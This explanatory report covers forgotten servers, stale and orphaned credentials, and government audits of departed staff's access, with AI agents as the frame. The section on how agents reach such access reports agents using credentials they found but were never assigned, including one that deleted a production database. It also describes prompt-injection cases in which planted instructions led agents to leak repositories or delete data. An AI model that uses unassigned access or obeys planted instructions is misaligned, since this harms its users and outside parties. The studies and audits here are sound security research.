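# Forgotten infrastructure and stale permissions as openings for AI agents

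## Forgotten machines, stale permissions and how they arise

A forgotten asset is a machine, device, storage space or web name that still works, or that other systems still rely on, but that nobody in the organisation maintains or is responsible for. A stale permission is an access right that still works after it is no longer needed. Both build up unintentionally in ordinary organisations, and both give intruders a way in. *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces many incidents in New Zealand and abroad to systems that went unpatched because people had forgotten them.

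AI agents have added a new kind of user to this old problem. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent as a model that is given tools, credentials and an objective, and then chooses its own actions. An agent working inside a company therefore acts with some of the company's access rights, which may include rights that nobody remembers granting.

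### Accounts, keys and permissions

An account is an entry in a computer system that represents someone or something allowed to use it. A service account belongs to software rather than a person. The University of Tennessee's glossary entry *Service Accounts* defines it as an account that lets automated processes or applications work with other systems without a user stepping in. For example, a program that copies a shop's sales into a database at three in the morning needs one because no employee is there to log in.

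A person or program using an account has to prove its identity with a credential, which can be a password, a key or a token. A key is a long string of characters that a program stores and uses with each request. A token is a string that a system issues to stand in for a login, often for a limited time or purpose. Some credentials expire automatically, sometimes within minutes, but a long-lived credential works until someone revokes it.

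Permissions determine what an account may do once it is inside, such as reading a table, deleting a file or creating other accounts. Least privilege is the rule that an account holds only the permissions its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work. It explains that companies settled for the looser practice of granting permissions by role because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An accountant, for example, gets the same permissions as other accountants, including any that this week's work doesn't require.

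### One server and one account, from purchase to neglect

An imaginary retailer buys a server to produce nightly sales reports. An engineer installs it, gives it a web name so that shop managers can open the reports, and starts a second server for testing. She also creates a service account so that the reporting program can read the sales database. The program needs only two tables, but she gives it access to the whole database because that works at the first attempt and the managers are waiting. Heaton (2026), in a consultant's article titled *The logins that were never a person*, describes this as the usual course of events and calls narrowing the access later "a job with no deadline".

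Three years on, the engineer has changed teams and then left. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem at Facebook. It defines an asset's owner as the set of people who take responsibility for it, and calls the asset unowned if that set is ever empty. Facebook had procedures to prevent empty sets, so the harder question was whether the recorded owner was still the right one. Reorganisations and role changes kept altering the answer. For some assets the best candidate had just left the company, and for others several people were equally plausible, which also made it hard to act. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs, Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months, partly because staff were then making a push to correct the records. Our retailer is making no such push, and its records still name the engineer.

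The service account is forgotten sooner than the server. Companies usually run a joiner-mover-leaver process, which opens, changes and closes a person's accounts as that person arrives, changes roles and leaves. On the engineer's last day, it closes her own login but not the account she made for the program. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), service accounts, keys and tokens are typically created outside this process, and no one reviews them afterwards. The retailer now has an orphaned account, meaning one whose owner has left or can no longer be identified. Sound practice contributes to this. BYU–Hawaii's *Service Account Standards*, for instance, require a service account's privileges to be independent of any person's, so that a system keeps running when an administrator's permissions change. As a result, an administrator's departure doesn't trigger a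 check of the service account.

The retailer's lists no longer match. Purchasing has a receipt for one server, the asset database lists it under an old name, and neither includes the test server, which the engineer started on rented cloud capacity. *Asset management*, guidance from the UK's NCSC, recommends comparing purchase records and cloud bills with the asset register to find things a company paid for but never registered. This comparison misses free cloud services because they produce no bill. It can also miss much of what the guidance calls shadow IT, meaning equipment and services that staff use for work outside the official processes.

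Then the retailer buys a new reporting system, and the managers stop opening the old reports, but no alarm goes off. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and Remove Unused Servers*, a US government page that draws on a 2010 study by the industry group Green Grid, says that traditional monitoring tools track availability and performance, so they can overlook a healthy but idle machine. It adds that overworked staff have more urgent jobs, like to keep spares running "just in case", and fear breaking a promise of continuous service. In the survey the page draws on, a third of IT managers had never tried to identify unused servers.

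The fear has some basis. *Decommissioning assets*, published by the UK's NCSC in 2025, warns that retiring equipment can be expensive and complex, and gives the example of a temperature controller whose removal causes everything else in the room to overheat. Engineers are also blamed for switching off the wrong machine but not for leaving a useless one running. "Nobody gets promoted for going around in the data center and unplugging servers," said Ken Brill, founder of the data-centre body Uptime Institute, as quoted in Mission Critical's *Barclays, Sun Life Financial Win Uptime Institute's Third Annual Server Roundup*.

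Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* recounts how, nearly a decade earlier, the company's engineers lacked a good inventory and often did not know who owned which machine, so they turned off relatively inactive servers and waited to see who "screamed". They expected to find a few unused machines, but about 15% of the total were unused.

A comatose server, or zombie server, is one that is powered on but has shown no sign of activity for six months or more. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) estimated that about a quarter of servers were comatose in companies that had not tackled the problem. At sites whose managers had seen the figures, the share fell from 34% to 8% within a year. Such a fast drop suggests that the problem was more one of management and information than of technology.

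Suppose the retailer removes its server. The test server may remain because nobody listed it as part of the same project, and the service account may remain too. The web name can outlast both. If the name's entry still points to a cloud resource that the retailer has given up, that entry is a dangling record. If the retailer never removes the server, the maker will eventually stop issuing security fixes for the hardware, making it an end-of-support device.

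### Five properties to keep apart

People use "forgotten", "unused" and "zombie" loosely for several different conditions. In Microsoft's *Managing asset inventory in Office 365*, a zombie is a machine that is online without running the company's inventory program. Such a machine may be in heavy use, whereas Koomey and Taylor use the word for machines that do nothing. Five properties cover most of what these words can mean, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

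| Property | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | It does no work | Records of activity over a long period |
| Unowned | Nobody takes responsibility for it | A search for a person or team who accepts it |
| Unmonitored | Nobody would notice if its behaviour changed | A check of which records staff collect and read |
| Reachable from outside | Someone beyond the organisation can connect to it, or use the credential from there | An authorised check from outside the network |
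| Useful to an intruder | It offers data, computing power or a way into other systems | A list of what it holds and what it may do |

An audit for idle machines will mark a busy server with no owner as healthy, even though its steady traffic makes it more likely to hold current data. A Microsoft engineer remarks in the company's account that responding to an attack takes longer if staff must first find out who owns the machine.

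An idle server is much safer if staff watch it closely. A company might keep one as a spare, install its security fixes on time and set an alert for any login. The server's idleness would then help the defenders, because an intruder's arrival would be the only event on it in months. A count of comatose servers would still include it if it showed no activity during the study.

A valid key that nobody has used for two years is idle, but no one can tell from its usage records whether it is still needed. It might be an emergency key that the company keeps for the day its normal logins fail, or it might be the retailer's reporting key after the program stopped. Its disuse also doesn't indicate whether an outsider has a copy or what the key would open. A stale key can also be in constant use by a program whose output nobody reads.

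Most studies measure only one of the five. Koomey and Taylor measured activity on the network, in the processor and in memory. They also call zombie servers an open door for intruders, reasoning that a machine doing nothing useful probably lacks the latest fixes. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the fixes were installed, so the fact that a quarter of servers were comatose does not show that a quarter were vulnerable. Microsoft's Scream Test came closer to measuring whether machines were needed, but a lack of complaints can mislead too, because some of the company's machines had work for only a few days a month. Heaton reports a survey of 750 security leaders by the security company SpyCloud, in which 95% believed they had adequate visibility of their machine accounts but 36% actually monitored them. SpyCloud sells protection against this problem, and Heaton rightly advises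 caution with its percentages.

### Stale, exposed and too broad

Access can also go wrong in three ways that news reports and vendors' surveys often treat as one. Stale access has outlived its purpose. Exposed access relies on a credential that unauthorised people can read, for instance because a programmer left it in public code. Overly broad access opens more than the task requires. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, separates these problems in its 2025 list for "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that software uses. The *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, an unofficial Japanese translation, shows entries for improper offboarding, secret leakage and excessive privilege. It also shows one for long-lived secrets, which are a different kind of fault because they give the other three more time to do harm.

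The retailer's service account was too broad from its first day, but it became stale only when the managers moved to the new system. If the engineer had published its key by mistake in the first week, the access would have been exposed while the company still depended on it. Staff can delete stale access and narrow access that is too broad, but they need to replace an exposed credential even if the account is in daily use and has exactly the right permissions. Counting leaked keys is therefore a poor way to estimate how much stale access exists, and auditing departed employees' accounts will not find the leaks.

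### How an AI agent comes to such access

The simplest way for an agent to get such access is for someone to grant it along with the agent's job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that connects to a code-hosting service with one of its user's broad tokens. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach, including any the user has not opened for years. Such access also tends to grow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments as people connect more tools. The same paper argues that withdrawing an agent's access is harder than closing a departing employee's account, because an employee has a known last day, while an agent's access may need to be revoked when a task ends,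 a tool is removed, the model changes or there are signs of tampering, and someone has to watch for each of these.

An agent can also come across a credential during a task. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models as database agents with restricted permissions and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents saw it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, mostly after the database had refused a request. In the one task designed around the credential, agents never found it in 288 trials, so the rate of misuse depends heavily on how often agents come across a credential.

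Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three stronger coding models for "overeagerness", meaning surprising and sometimes reckless actions that pursue the user's goal but go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. They cut off a real coding session partway through and had another model play the user and the computer from there. The agent had to submit some code, but the system rejected its credential, and a nearby file contained a named colleague's valid credential. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. The rate must be higher among sessions where the agent saw the credential, because in some sessions it never took a step that would have revealed the file.

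The two experiments tested whether an agent will use access that nobody assigned to it. Neither involved stale access, since the colleague still needed that credential and the administrator's was just in the wrong place. But an agent that finds a leftover key faces the same choice. Similar incidents have occurred outside such experiments. A coding agent at the company PocketOS found an overly broad token in an unrelated file and deleted a production database. OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents under test had found publicly exposed credentials and used some of them to enter other companies' services.

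Finally, an attacker can direct the agent to the access by hiding instructions in the web pages, documents and messages it reads as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker without permissions uses those of a program that has them. Every stale permission the agent holds increases what the attacker can do. Removing excess permissions limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Kaya and colleagues hid an instruction in a customer support note and gave their agents a least-privilege setup that still allowed them to delete rows. On four of the database systems, deletions requested in the note accounted for between a third and a little over half of the original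 data lost.

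## Measurements of idle servers in company data centres

The main counts of idle company servers come from energy researchers, who were concerned with wasted electricity and money rather than intruders. Jonathan Koomey, a research fellow at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor, a partner at the sustainability consultancy Anthesis, reported in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (2015) that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers were comatose. Their 2017 follow-up, the source of the one-quarter estimate in the previous section, covered about four times as many servers.

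The consultancy McKinsey, in 2008, and the Uptime Institute had each already put the share at "up to 30%". That is an upper limit, whereas Koomey and Taylor measured an average across a sample, so the figures agree less closely than they seem to. *Performance Provisioning and Energy Efficiency in Cloud and Distributed Computing Systems* (2014) cites a lower estimate from a study by the company 1E and the Alliance to Save Energy, which found that 4.7 million of 44 million servers worldwide, or about 11%, were doing no useful work.

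### What the software recorded

Both papers used data from TSO Logic, which sold efficiency software for data centres. Its program queried customers' servers over the network and listed those that had received no work. Koomey and Taylor argue that processor and memory readings alone cannot establish that a server is comatose, and that operators also need to know what traffic and which users reach it. In the survey that ENERGY STAR draws on, 22% of IT managers relied on monitoring tools that reported very low use, while 35% periodically asked the owners of applications whether they still needed them, which does not help when a server's owner has left.

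The 2014 sample covered five facilities. It excluded servers waiting to go into service but included those a company would never use because it had bought too many. "Comatose" therefore covers both abandoned machines that hold old data and accounts and surplus machines that never held any.

Koomey and Taylor gave fuller definitions in 2017. The software took a reading every five minutes, grouped the readings into quarter-hours and marked each quarter-hour as active or inactive. A server was active if at least 5% of its quarter-hours were active, and idle if it showed some activity but fell below 5%. It was comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for six months or more.

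The paper counts 5,760 quarter-hours in the six-month period and sets the threshold at 5% of them, or 288. But 5,760 quarter-hours make only 60 days. Six months would contain about 17,500, and the threshold would be about 876. The stated number would fill 180 days if each interval lasted 45 minutes, but the paper gives 15. The paper does not explain the mismatch, which matters because a server that produces accounts once a quarter could easily do nothing for 60 days. Even a full six-month window would miss the activity of some machines that work once a year.

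"No activity" can't mean literally none, because a server that is switched on always uses some memory and processor time, and TSO Logic's own queries were network traffic. The software must have ignored some background level of activity, but the definitions don't include a threshold.

One of the five original facilities did not release its data for 2015, and seven new ones joined, so the paper has several overlapping samples.

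| Physical servers in the sample | Year of data | Share comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Five original facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Four of those five, without the one that later dropped out | 2014 | 34% |
| Seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Four original and seven new facilities | 2015 | About 20% |
| Five original facilities and seven new ones | 2014 for the original, 2015 for the new | 25% |

The 20% figure is the unadjusted result for 2015. Koomey and Taylor preferred the 25% figure because they wanted an estimate for companies that had not yet acted, and the four original facilities had removed most of their comatose servers after seeing the first results. That choice is reasonable, but it means the headline figure combines data from two years.

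The second row shows how much the result depends on which companies are in the sample. Leaving out one facility with about 1,000 servers raises the 2014 share by four percentage points, which implies that fewer than a fifth of that facility's servers were comatose. All the facilities were customers of TSO Logic, so they were not a random sample. They may have bought the software because they suspected waste, which would raise the share, or because they managed their equipment more carefully than most, which would lower it. Koomey and Taylor did the 2017 work in their own time without outside funding, and warn against drawing precise conclusions until much larger samples are available.

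The 2017 paper also counted virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Companies had adopted them partly to get more work out of each server, but about 30% were comatose, compared with the 20% of physical servers shown in the table. Both figures are from 2015 and cover the four original and seven new facilities. About 10% of the physical machines meant to host virtual machines were also comatose, including some with no virtual machines on them.

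### From 4,000 servers to 10 million

The 2015 paper put the number of comatose servers at 3.6 million in the United States and 10 million worldwide. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), gives the American figure as 30% of the 12 million servers in businesses and other organisations. For the worldwide figure, Koomey and Taylor took 30% of the 35 million servers that the market research firm IDC had counted in 2012, and rounded the result down from 10.5 million.

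Anthesis' press release *30% of Servers Are Sitting "Comatose"* (2015) multiplied 10 million servers by an assumed average cost of $3,000 to reach $30 billion of idle capital. This figure excludes buildings and running costs. It also values every server at what a company might have paid for it, although one forgotten for years would sell for far less.

The estimate of wasted power is based on different data, from a 2012 Uptime Institute contest. Participants identified about 20,000 comatose servers, and switching them off saved 5 megawatts of computing load and another 4 of cooling and other infrastructure. That is 450 watts per server, or 4.5 gigawatts for 10 million servers, which is consistent with the paper's "more than 4 gigawatts".

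All the server totals, and the dollar and power figures based on them, depend on the 30% from five facilities. TSO Logic's customers in the sample were North American companies, but the world total applies their percentage to every server, including those of the large internet companies, which had strong reasons to keep their machines busy. Koomey himself called the initial sample small in *Our latest research on comatose servers*. With the later 25%, the same calculations give 3 million servers in the United States and just under 9 million worldwide. The 2017 paper does not recalculate the totals. It says the idle capital "no doubt" runs to tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone, but 3.6 million servers at $3,000 each would come to about $11 billion.

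Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that the number of servers in American data centres grew from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, when 4.2 million of them contained specialised AI chips. Nobody has shown that the old figure of 30% comatose servers applies to the new total, so an estimate of 9 million comatose servers would be unsupported. The Berkeley figures cannot be used to derive a new percentage either, because Smith and colleagues calculate the number of servers from shipments and assumed lifetimes, and also assume how busy the AI servers are.

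### Newer figures on cloud machines and AI chips

We found no comparable count from 2023 to 2026. Recent studies cover far more machines than TSO Logic did, but they measure how much capacity is in use at a given time, not how many machines have been idle for six months.

For ordinary cloud computing, *Coach* (2025) followed more than one million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure service for two weeks in May 2024. It separates unused capacity into three kinds. The first is unsold or held in reserve by the provider. The second is stranded, as when a server has free memory but no free processors. The third is assigned to customers' virtual machines but not used. Only the third kind could include forgotten machines, and two weeks is too short to tell them from machines that work once a month.

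*The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) classes only about 10% of the virtual machines in the software company SAP's cloud as optimally utilised. This means they are the right size for their work, so the other 90% can't be counted as idle. Many of those had too little memory.

The lowest figures come from Cast AI (2026), which reported average use of 8% for processors, 20% for memory and 5% for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Its data came from tens of thousands of clusters running Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across a group of machines. Cast AI sells software that raises these percentages, and it looked only at clusters that had not been optimised. Its co-founder concluded that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing", but this does not necessarily mean that 95% of the chips are idle. An average of 5% could mean that one chip in twenty is fully busy, or that every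 chip is in use but lightly loaded.

Other sources put GPU use much higher. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) cites a review that found typical use of 25% to 50% at Alibaba, Microsoft and other large operators. Zhang and Liao themselves study a different kind of waste, in which a job occupies GPUs but never finishes starting up. In records from Alibaba, this happened to 52.70% of about 40 million job runs. A short run on one GPU counts as much as a long run on sixteen, so this does not mean that half the chips were wasted. In the subset they modelled, half the runs had a stated duration of about 25 minutes or less.

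Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, measured 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time assigned to them. For another 24%, no program was loaded, often because the job was still downloading a model or preparing data. For the remaining 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing for at least five seconds at a stretch. In one job, an inactive GPU drew about 110 watts with a program loaded and 35 watts after the program ended. However, a pause of a few seconds in a job someone is waiting for is very different from a forgotten server.

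### Why inactivity does not show neglect

The same Alibaba cluster shows how closely a company can monitor capacity it isn't using. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analysed 155,410 GPUs over six months of 2025. High-priority jobs held 68% of the capacity, and cheaper, interruptible jobs raised the total to 93%. Yet the median online service used only 6% of its GPUs' computing power. Alibaba's departments told the researchers that they reserved extra capacity to handle daily peaks, special events and the failure of other machines. Every 20 seconds, the company recorded what each running task was doing.

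TSO Logic's customers were also monitoring their servers, at least to the extent that they had installed software that reported on them. The studies did not test whether anyone would have noticed a strange login on a comatose server. The count also probably excluded machines more thoroughly forgotten than most of those in the sample, because the software could report only on servers it could query. A machine that was missing from the company's records, or on a network the software didn't cover, would probably not have been counted.

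Koomey and Taylor first warned in 2017 that comatose servers probably lack security fixes, but they did not test this. Koomey, in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, called the issue important but often overlooked. An intruder would also need to be able to connect to an unpatched server, and the paper does not identify which servers outsiders could reach or address whether such a server would be of any use to an AI agent.

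The inference still has some merit. Installing a fix uses the network and the processor, so a server with truly no activity for six months cannot have installed one in that time. But how much activity TSO Logic's software treated as background is unstated. If it ignored routine maintenance, a server that received every update automatically could still have counted as comatose.

The definition also excludes some of the servers that would matter most to a security team. If an intruder had taken over a forgotten server and was running programs on it, the software would have recorded network and processor activity and classed the machine as idle or active.

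## Audits of departed staff's access and equipment

The server counts came from companies that had bought a particular program and agreed to share its results. Inspectors general, the independent offices that audit most large US federal agencies, have a legal right to see agency records, so they don't depend on volunteers. Several have recently checked what happens to accounts, identity cards and laptops when staff leave.

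Auditors often take a list of leavers from the personnel records and look up each name in the systems that person used. For the audited organisation, this gives a firmer answer than a survey such as SpyCloud's, because auditors check the accounts directly rather than rely on what respondents believe. Some audits also include penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. The agency replies in writing to a draft, and the auditors publish its reply with their findings.

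The office of inspector general (OIG) at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, checked the records of 20 of the 134 full-time employees who left in the 2024 fiscal year. FTC OIG's *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) compared the software record of each departure with other evidence of what had happened. Staff had marked office keys as returned before they came back in 10 of 12 cases, and had done the same with identity cards in 9 of 20. They did this because the facilities group used the same software to count current employees, and unfinished departures made its headcount wrong. Anyone relying on the FTC's own records would have counted those keys and cards as returned while they were still outstanding.

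All 20 departures were still open in the system, but only because a single confirmation task was unfinished in each. The laptop records are more worrying. None of the 20 showed clearly what equipment the person had received and returned, and the inventory had gaps because the FTC had not moved all its records out of an older system. Six of 16 subscriptions to legal databases stayed open for between 8 and 59 days after the employee left. FTC OIG found no security incident resulting from these lapses. The FTC stopped closing tasks early and agreed to appoint a single coordinator and write clearer procedures. The auditors chose the 20 employees by judgement, not at random, so the results cannot be generalized to the other 114. The published tests include no figure for ordinary network accounts.

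### Tax service staff on paid leave

The largest number comes from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2025 the federal government offered employees deferred resignation, which generally let them stop work within weeks but keep their pay and benefits until 30 September. By June nearly 21,500 IRS employees were on leave under such offers. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, had been examining the agency's access controls since a contractor admitted in 2023 to taking tax return information on thousands of the country's wealthiest people. TIGTA found that about 17,000 of the employees on leave (79%) still had access to the IRS network, and more than 14,000 still had access to at least one sensitive system. At first, the IRS also had no policy for collecting or disabling the identity cards of people on leave.

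The employees' permissions went stale when their leave began, months before their resignations took effect. They no longer had any work that required the access, and TIGTA concluded that they had no legitimate business reason to keep it. A process that closes accounts on the last day of employment would have missed these accounts because the employees were still on the payroll. Someone on leave might need the network for something minor, such as looking up a payslip, but that would not explain access to sensitive systems, so the 14,000 figure is stronger evidence of stale access. The IRS knew whose accounts these were, so they were not orphaned.

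The network figure matters because permissions inside a system are harder to use without network access. TIGTA (2025) describes an earlier check, in July 2023, which found that 279 people whom the IRS had recorded as separated still had access to at least one sensitive system. The IRS had already removed their network access, which it said reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Contractors pose a different problem because the agency may not record that they have left. TIGTA (2024) examined 1,821 former contractor employees and found that 63 had not returned their identity cards as of October 2023, including 13 who still had active network access. The IRS was then correcting a personnel system that showed former contractor staff as active, but by January 2024 it had marked only 51% of those TIGTA reviewed as separated.

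### Missing laptops and phones

TIGTA examined the 2025 departures again in an audit published in August 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet covering government technology, the auditors traced more than 32,000 devices and other IT assets assigned to about 22,000 employees who left between April and July 2025. In November 2025, the IRS still listed 1,308 of these assets, or 4%, as unreturned. By April 2026, it had found 714 of those, and 594 were still missing.

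More than half of the equipment listed as unreturned was found once people looked for it. Some managers had collected laptops and never passed them to the local IT office. Some local offices had not shipped equipment to the depot or had not updated the records, and depot staff did not always log what arrived. IRS policy required departing employees to return equipment but set no deadline, and the agency had no policy for charging them if they didn't.

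The 594 missing items were worth $274,822, or about $463 each. Their contents matter more than their value because nobody had wiped the laptops and smartphones, which could hold taxpayer information. In May 2026 the IRS recorded the items as lost and reported them to TIGTA's investigators as stolen. The investigators would not open a case without evidence that managers had tried to contact the former employees.

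The same audit covered a programme that lets staff use their own phones and other devices for work. Of 52 participants who left between February and July 2025, 23 kept their access. TIGTA told the IRS on 1 October, and the IRS removed all 23 the next day. All of them had taken deferred resignation, which generally kept people on the payroll until 30 September, so they may have had access for months after they stopped working but only a day or two after their employment ended.

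The auditors also found that the IRS's central store of activity logs had received nothing from the equipment-tracking system, which had moved to the cloud in November 2024. The staff in charge of the log store told the auditors they had not known the tracking system existed. The system was in daily use and had an owner, but the IRS's security staff could not properly monitor it for misuse. The IRS accepted all four of TIGTA's recommendations, which included sending the missing logs to the central store and setting deadlines for returning equipment.

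According to NARA OIG's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), the US National Archives' IT department did not compare the list of departed employees with the equipment inventory each month, which limited the agency's ability to confirm that departed staff had returned their equipment.

### Access that survived its own removal

Even when staff withdraw a permission on time, the change may not reach the system that the permission applies to. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) concerns a cloud platform that holds more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. The IRS manages permissions for it in a separate request system, which should notify the platform's team whenever someone loses a permission. Nobody had set up the notifications correctly for certain users, so they kept their access after the IRS removed their permissions.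 Some of them logged in. They could reach 38 datasets, though TIGTA's review of the access logs identified no unauthorised access to taxpayer records.

The published report redacts the number of users involved, so the scale is unknown. The platform's team had found the same people in its own account review and removed them immediately, which is a reason to check by hand even where an automatic process exists.

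Four other accounts had been inactive for at least 90 days, at which point IRS rules require staff to disable them. The platform's managers couldn't do so because the platform runs on the Treasury Department's cloud. The Treasury disables inactive accounts once a month, and removal takes another two weeks. For much the same reason, the IRS couldn't bring the platform's 14 administrator-level accounts into its required monitoring system, a problem it had identified in January 2024. The IRS agreed with all four recommendations in this audit too, but expected to need another nine months to automate its reviews of who should have access.

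### The border agency's service account

A more dangerous fault at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gave all of its more than 76,000 network users access to a highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* (2026). Any of them could have changed passwords, permissions and security settings, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data. The inspector general of CBP's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, audited the agency from October 2024 to December 2025, using interviews, system records and penetration tests, and published the results in September 2026. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, adds that the auditors found more than 100 ways users could make themselves administrators without authorisation.

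This access was too broad, but there is no sign that it was stale, because nothing suggests that 76,000 people had ever needed it. CBP did leave stale access in place by failing to promptly disable 20% of the employee accounts in the auditors' sample and 15% of the contractor accounts they identified. The two findings are worse in combination, because if an ordinary network account was enough to reach the service account, a departed worker's active account presumably was too.

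Of the employees who had moved to new positions within CBP, 17% kept access they no longer needed. These permissions attract less attention than a former employee's account, but they belong to someone who logs in every day. An AI agent working through that person's account could inherit them.

CBP attributed the faults to human error and its inability to track changes in accounts' access accurately, among other causes. Its access-management system did not cover all its applications, and it could not identify every privileged account on its network. It accepted all 12 recommendations. By July 2026 the auditors had closed one, after CBP gave them evidence that it had revoked the excessive privileges they had identified and had scanned for similar errors without finding any. They were keeping another open until CBP showed that its new alerts and response procedures worked. They also wanted proof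 that CBP had analysed each of the 100-odd paths and removed unnecessary access. CBP had given itself until the end of August to finish several other repairs, including a new way of removing departed contractors from its directories.

### How long late accounts stay open

An account "not disabled promptly" may have stayed open for a day or a year, and some older audits of the same department show why the difference matters. HSToday reports that at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), 75% of the leavers' accounts that auditors examined stayed active beyond the last workday. Supervisors were supposed to schedule each closure in advance, but often relied on automatic backup processes that disabled an account when the person's pay status changed or identity card became inactive. These processes eventually closed 214 of the 263 late accounts, so the 75% is a good measure of how often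 supervisors missed the deadline but overstates how many accounts stayed open indefinitely.

FEMA's backup, which is triggered by a change in pay status, would also have had trouble detecting departures like the IRS's deferred resignations, because those employees stayed on full pay. The IRS at first left their identity cards active.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a similar pattern. Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) reports that 159 of 190 departed staff still had access after their last day, and 25 still had it at least 45 days later. ICE's failure rate was therefore 84% or 13%, depending on the deadline. The 84% is comparable with CBP's 20% only if both audits allowed the same number of days.

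FEMA's records were even less complete for staff who moved within the agency. The auditors identified 2,797 people who changed offices between October 2020 and January 2022, and FEMA could not show that it had removed the access they no longer needed. This lack of evidence does not establish that all 2,797 had too much access.

The department's inspector general has now audited five of its agencies, most recently the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* attributes the problems at FEMA, ICE and the citizenship and immigration service to weak internal controls and oversight. *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that TSA did not consistently disable departed staff's accounts and did not review access annually. The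 auditors blamed staff shortages, limited resources and time, and inadequate policies. TSA has since begun monthly reviews and is developing a formal process for removing departed staff's access sooner.

### Australian audits

Similar failures appear in Australia, where the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) tests computer access each year when it audits government accounts. A former employee who can still log in to a finance system could alter the figures. In ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2024–25*, 65% of the 118 findings concerned IT controls. That category covers removing leavers' access, granting access and monitoring administrators, so the share due to leavers is smaller. The auditors had first raised 78% of all the findings in earlier years, which suggests that agencies are slow to fix such problems after auditors report them. In its *Interim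 Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2025–26*, ANAO judged the main controls fully effective at 13 of 27 large government bodies. At the other 14, the controls were good enough to support reliable accounts, apart from particular faults.

In an earlier round, the auditors found 1,451 users whose access to the Defence Department's network had not ended as the rules required. iTnews' *Defence automates IT access removal for ex-employees* describes the department's response, a service that automatically deactivates an account when its user's employment ends. IDM's *Four Agencies given 6-Month IT Governance Deadline* reports that 78% of the bodies assessed in that round had no effective control to monitor access or activity after a user had left, so they might not have noticed if a former employee had logged in.

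### Whether anyone used the access

Inspectors found many cases of access that could have been misused, but very little evidence of misuse. IRS officials produced evidence that neither the former employees with missing equipment nor the 23 personal-device users had connected to the network after leaving. If the logs were complete, no outsider used those people's accounts either. Someone could still have read the files on an unwiped laptop without leaving a trace on the IRS network. For the 17,000 employees on leave, TIGTA reported a risk of disclosure but no actual disclosure.

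A penetration test can establish that a path to administrator rights works, but finding out whether an intruder used it last year requires old logs. An agency that cannot track changes to its accounts may not have good ones.

Auditors also depend on agencies to hand over what they ask for. In *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, examined the access that six agencies gave to teams from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative set up in 2025. Two agencies did not respond to questions about which systems the teams could use. The other four reported access to more than 23 systems between them but supplied only partial information. After 18 months of work, GAO could not determine how extensive the access was.

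Private companies have no inspector general, and although they can commission the same tests, they seldom have to publish the results. There is little basis for applying the government percentages to them, because the IRS lost thousands of people within a few months under an unusual scheme, and CBP's worst fault was a single misconfigured account. A company with a few hundred employees and one good personnel system might do much better, or might never have checked. Most public figures on companies come from security vendors, which can see how old their customers' keys are but usually not whether the person who created them still works there.

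## Cloud data on old keys, leaked secrets and dormant AI agents

Many private companies let outside firms monitor their cloud accounts, and some of those firms publish statistics on what they see. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, explains that a customer usually creates a role in its cloud account that trusts the vendor's account. The vendor can then read whatever the role allows. Organisations had about ten such roles on average, with a median of three. One in ten let the vendor read all the data in the account or take the account over. A role that outlasts the vendor's contract is a stale permission, and Datadog advises customers to remove it.

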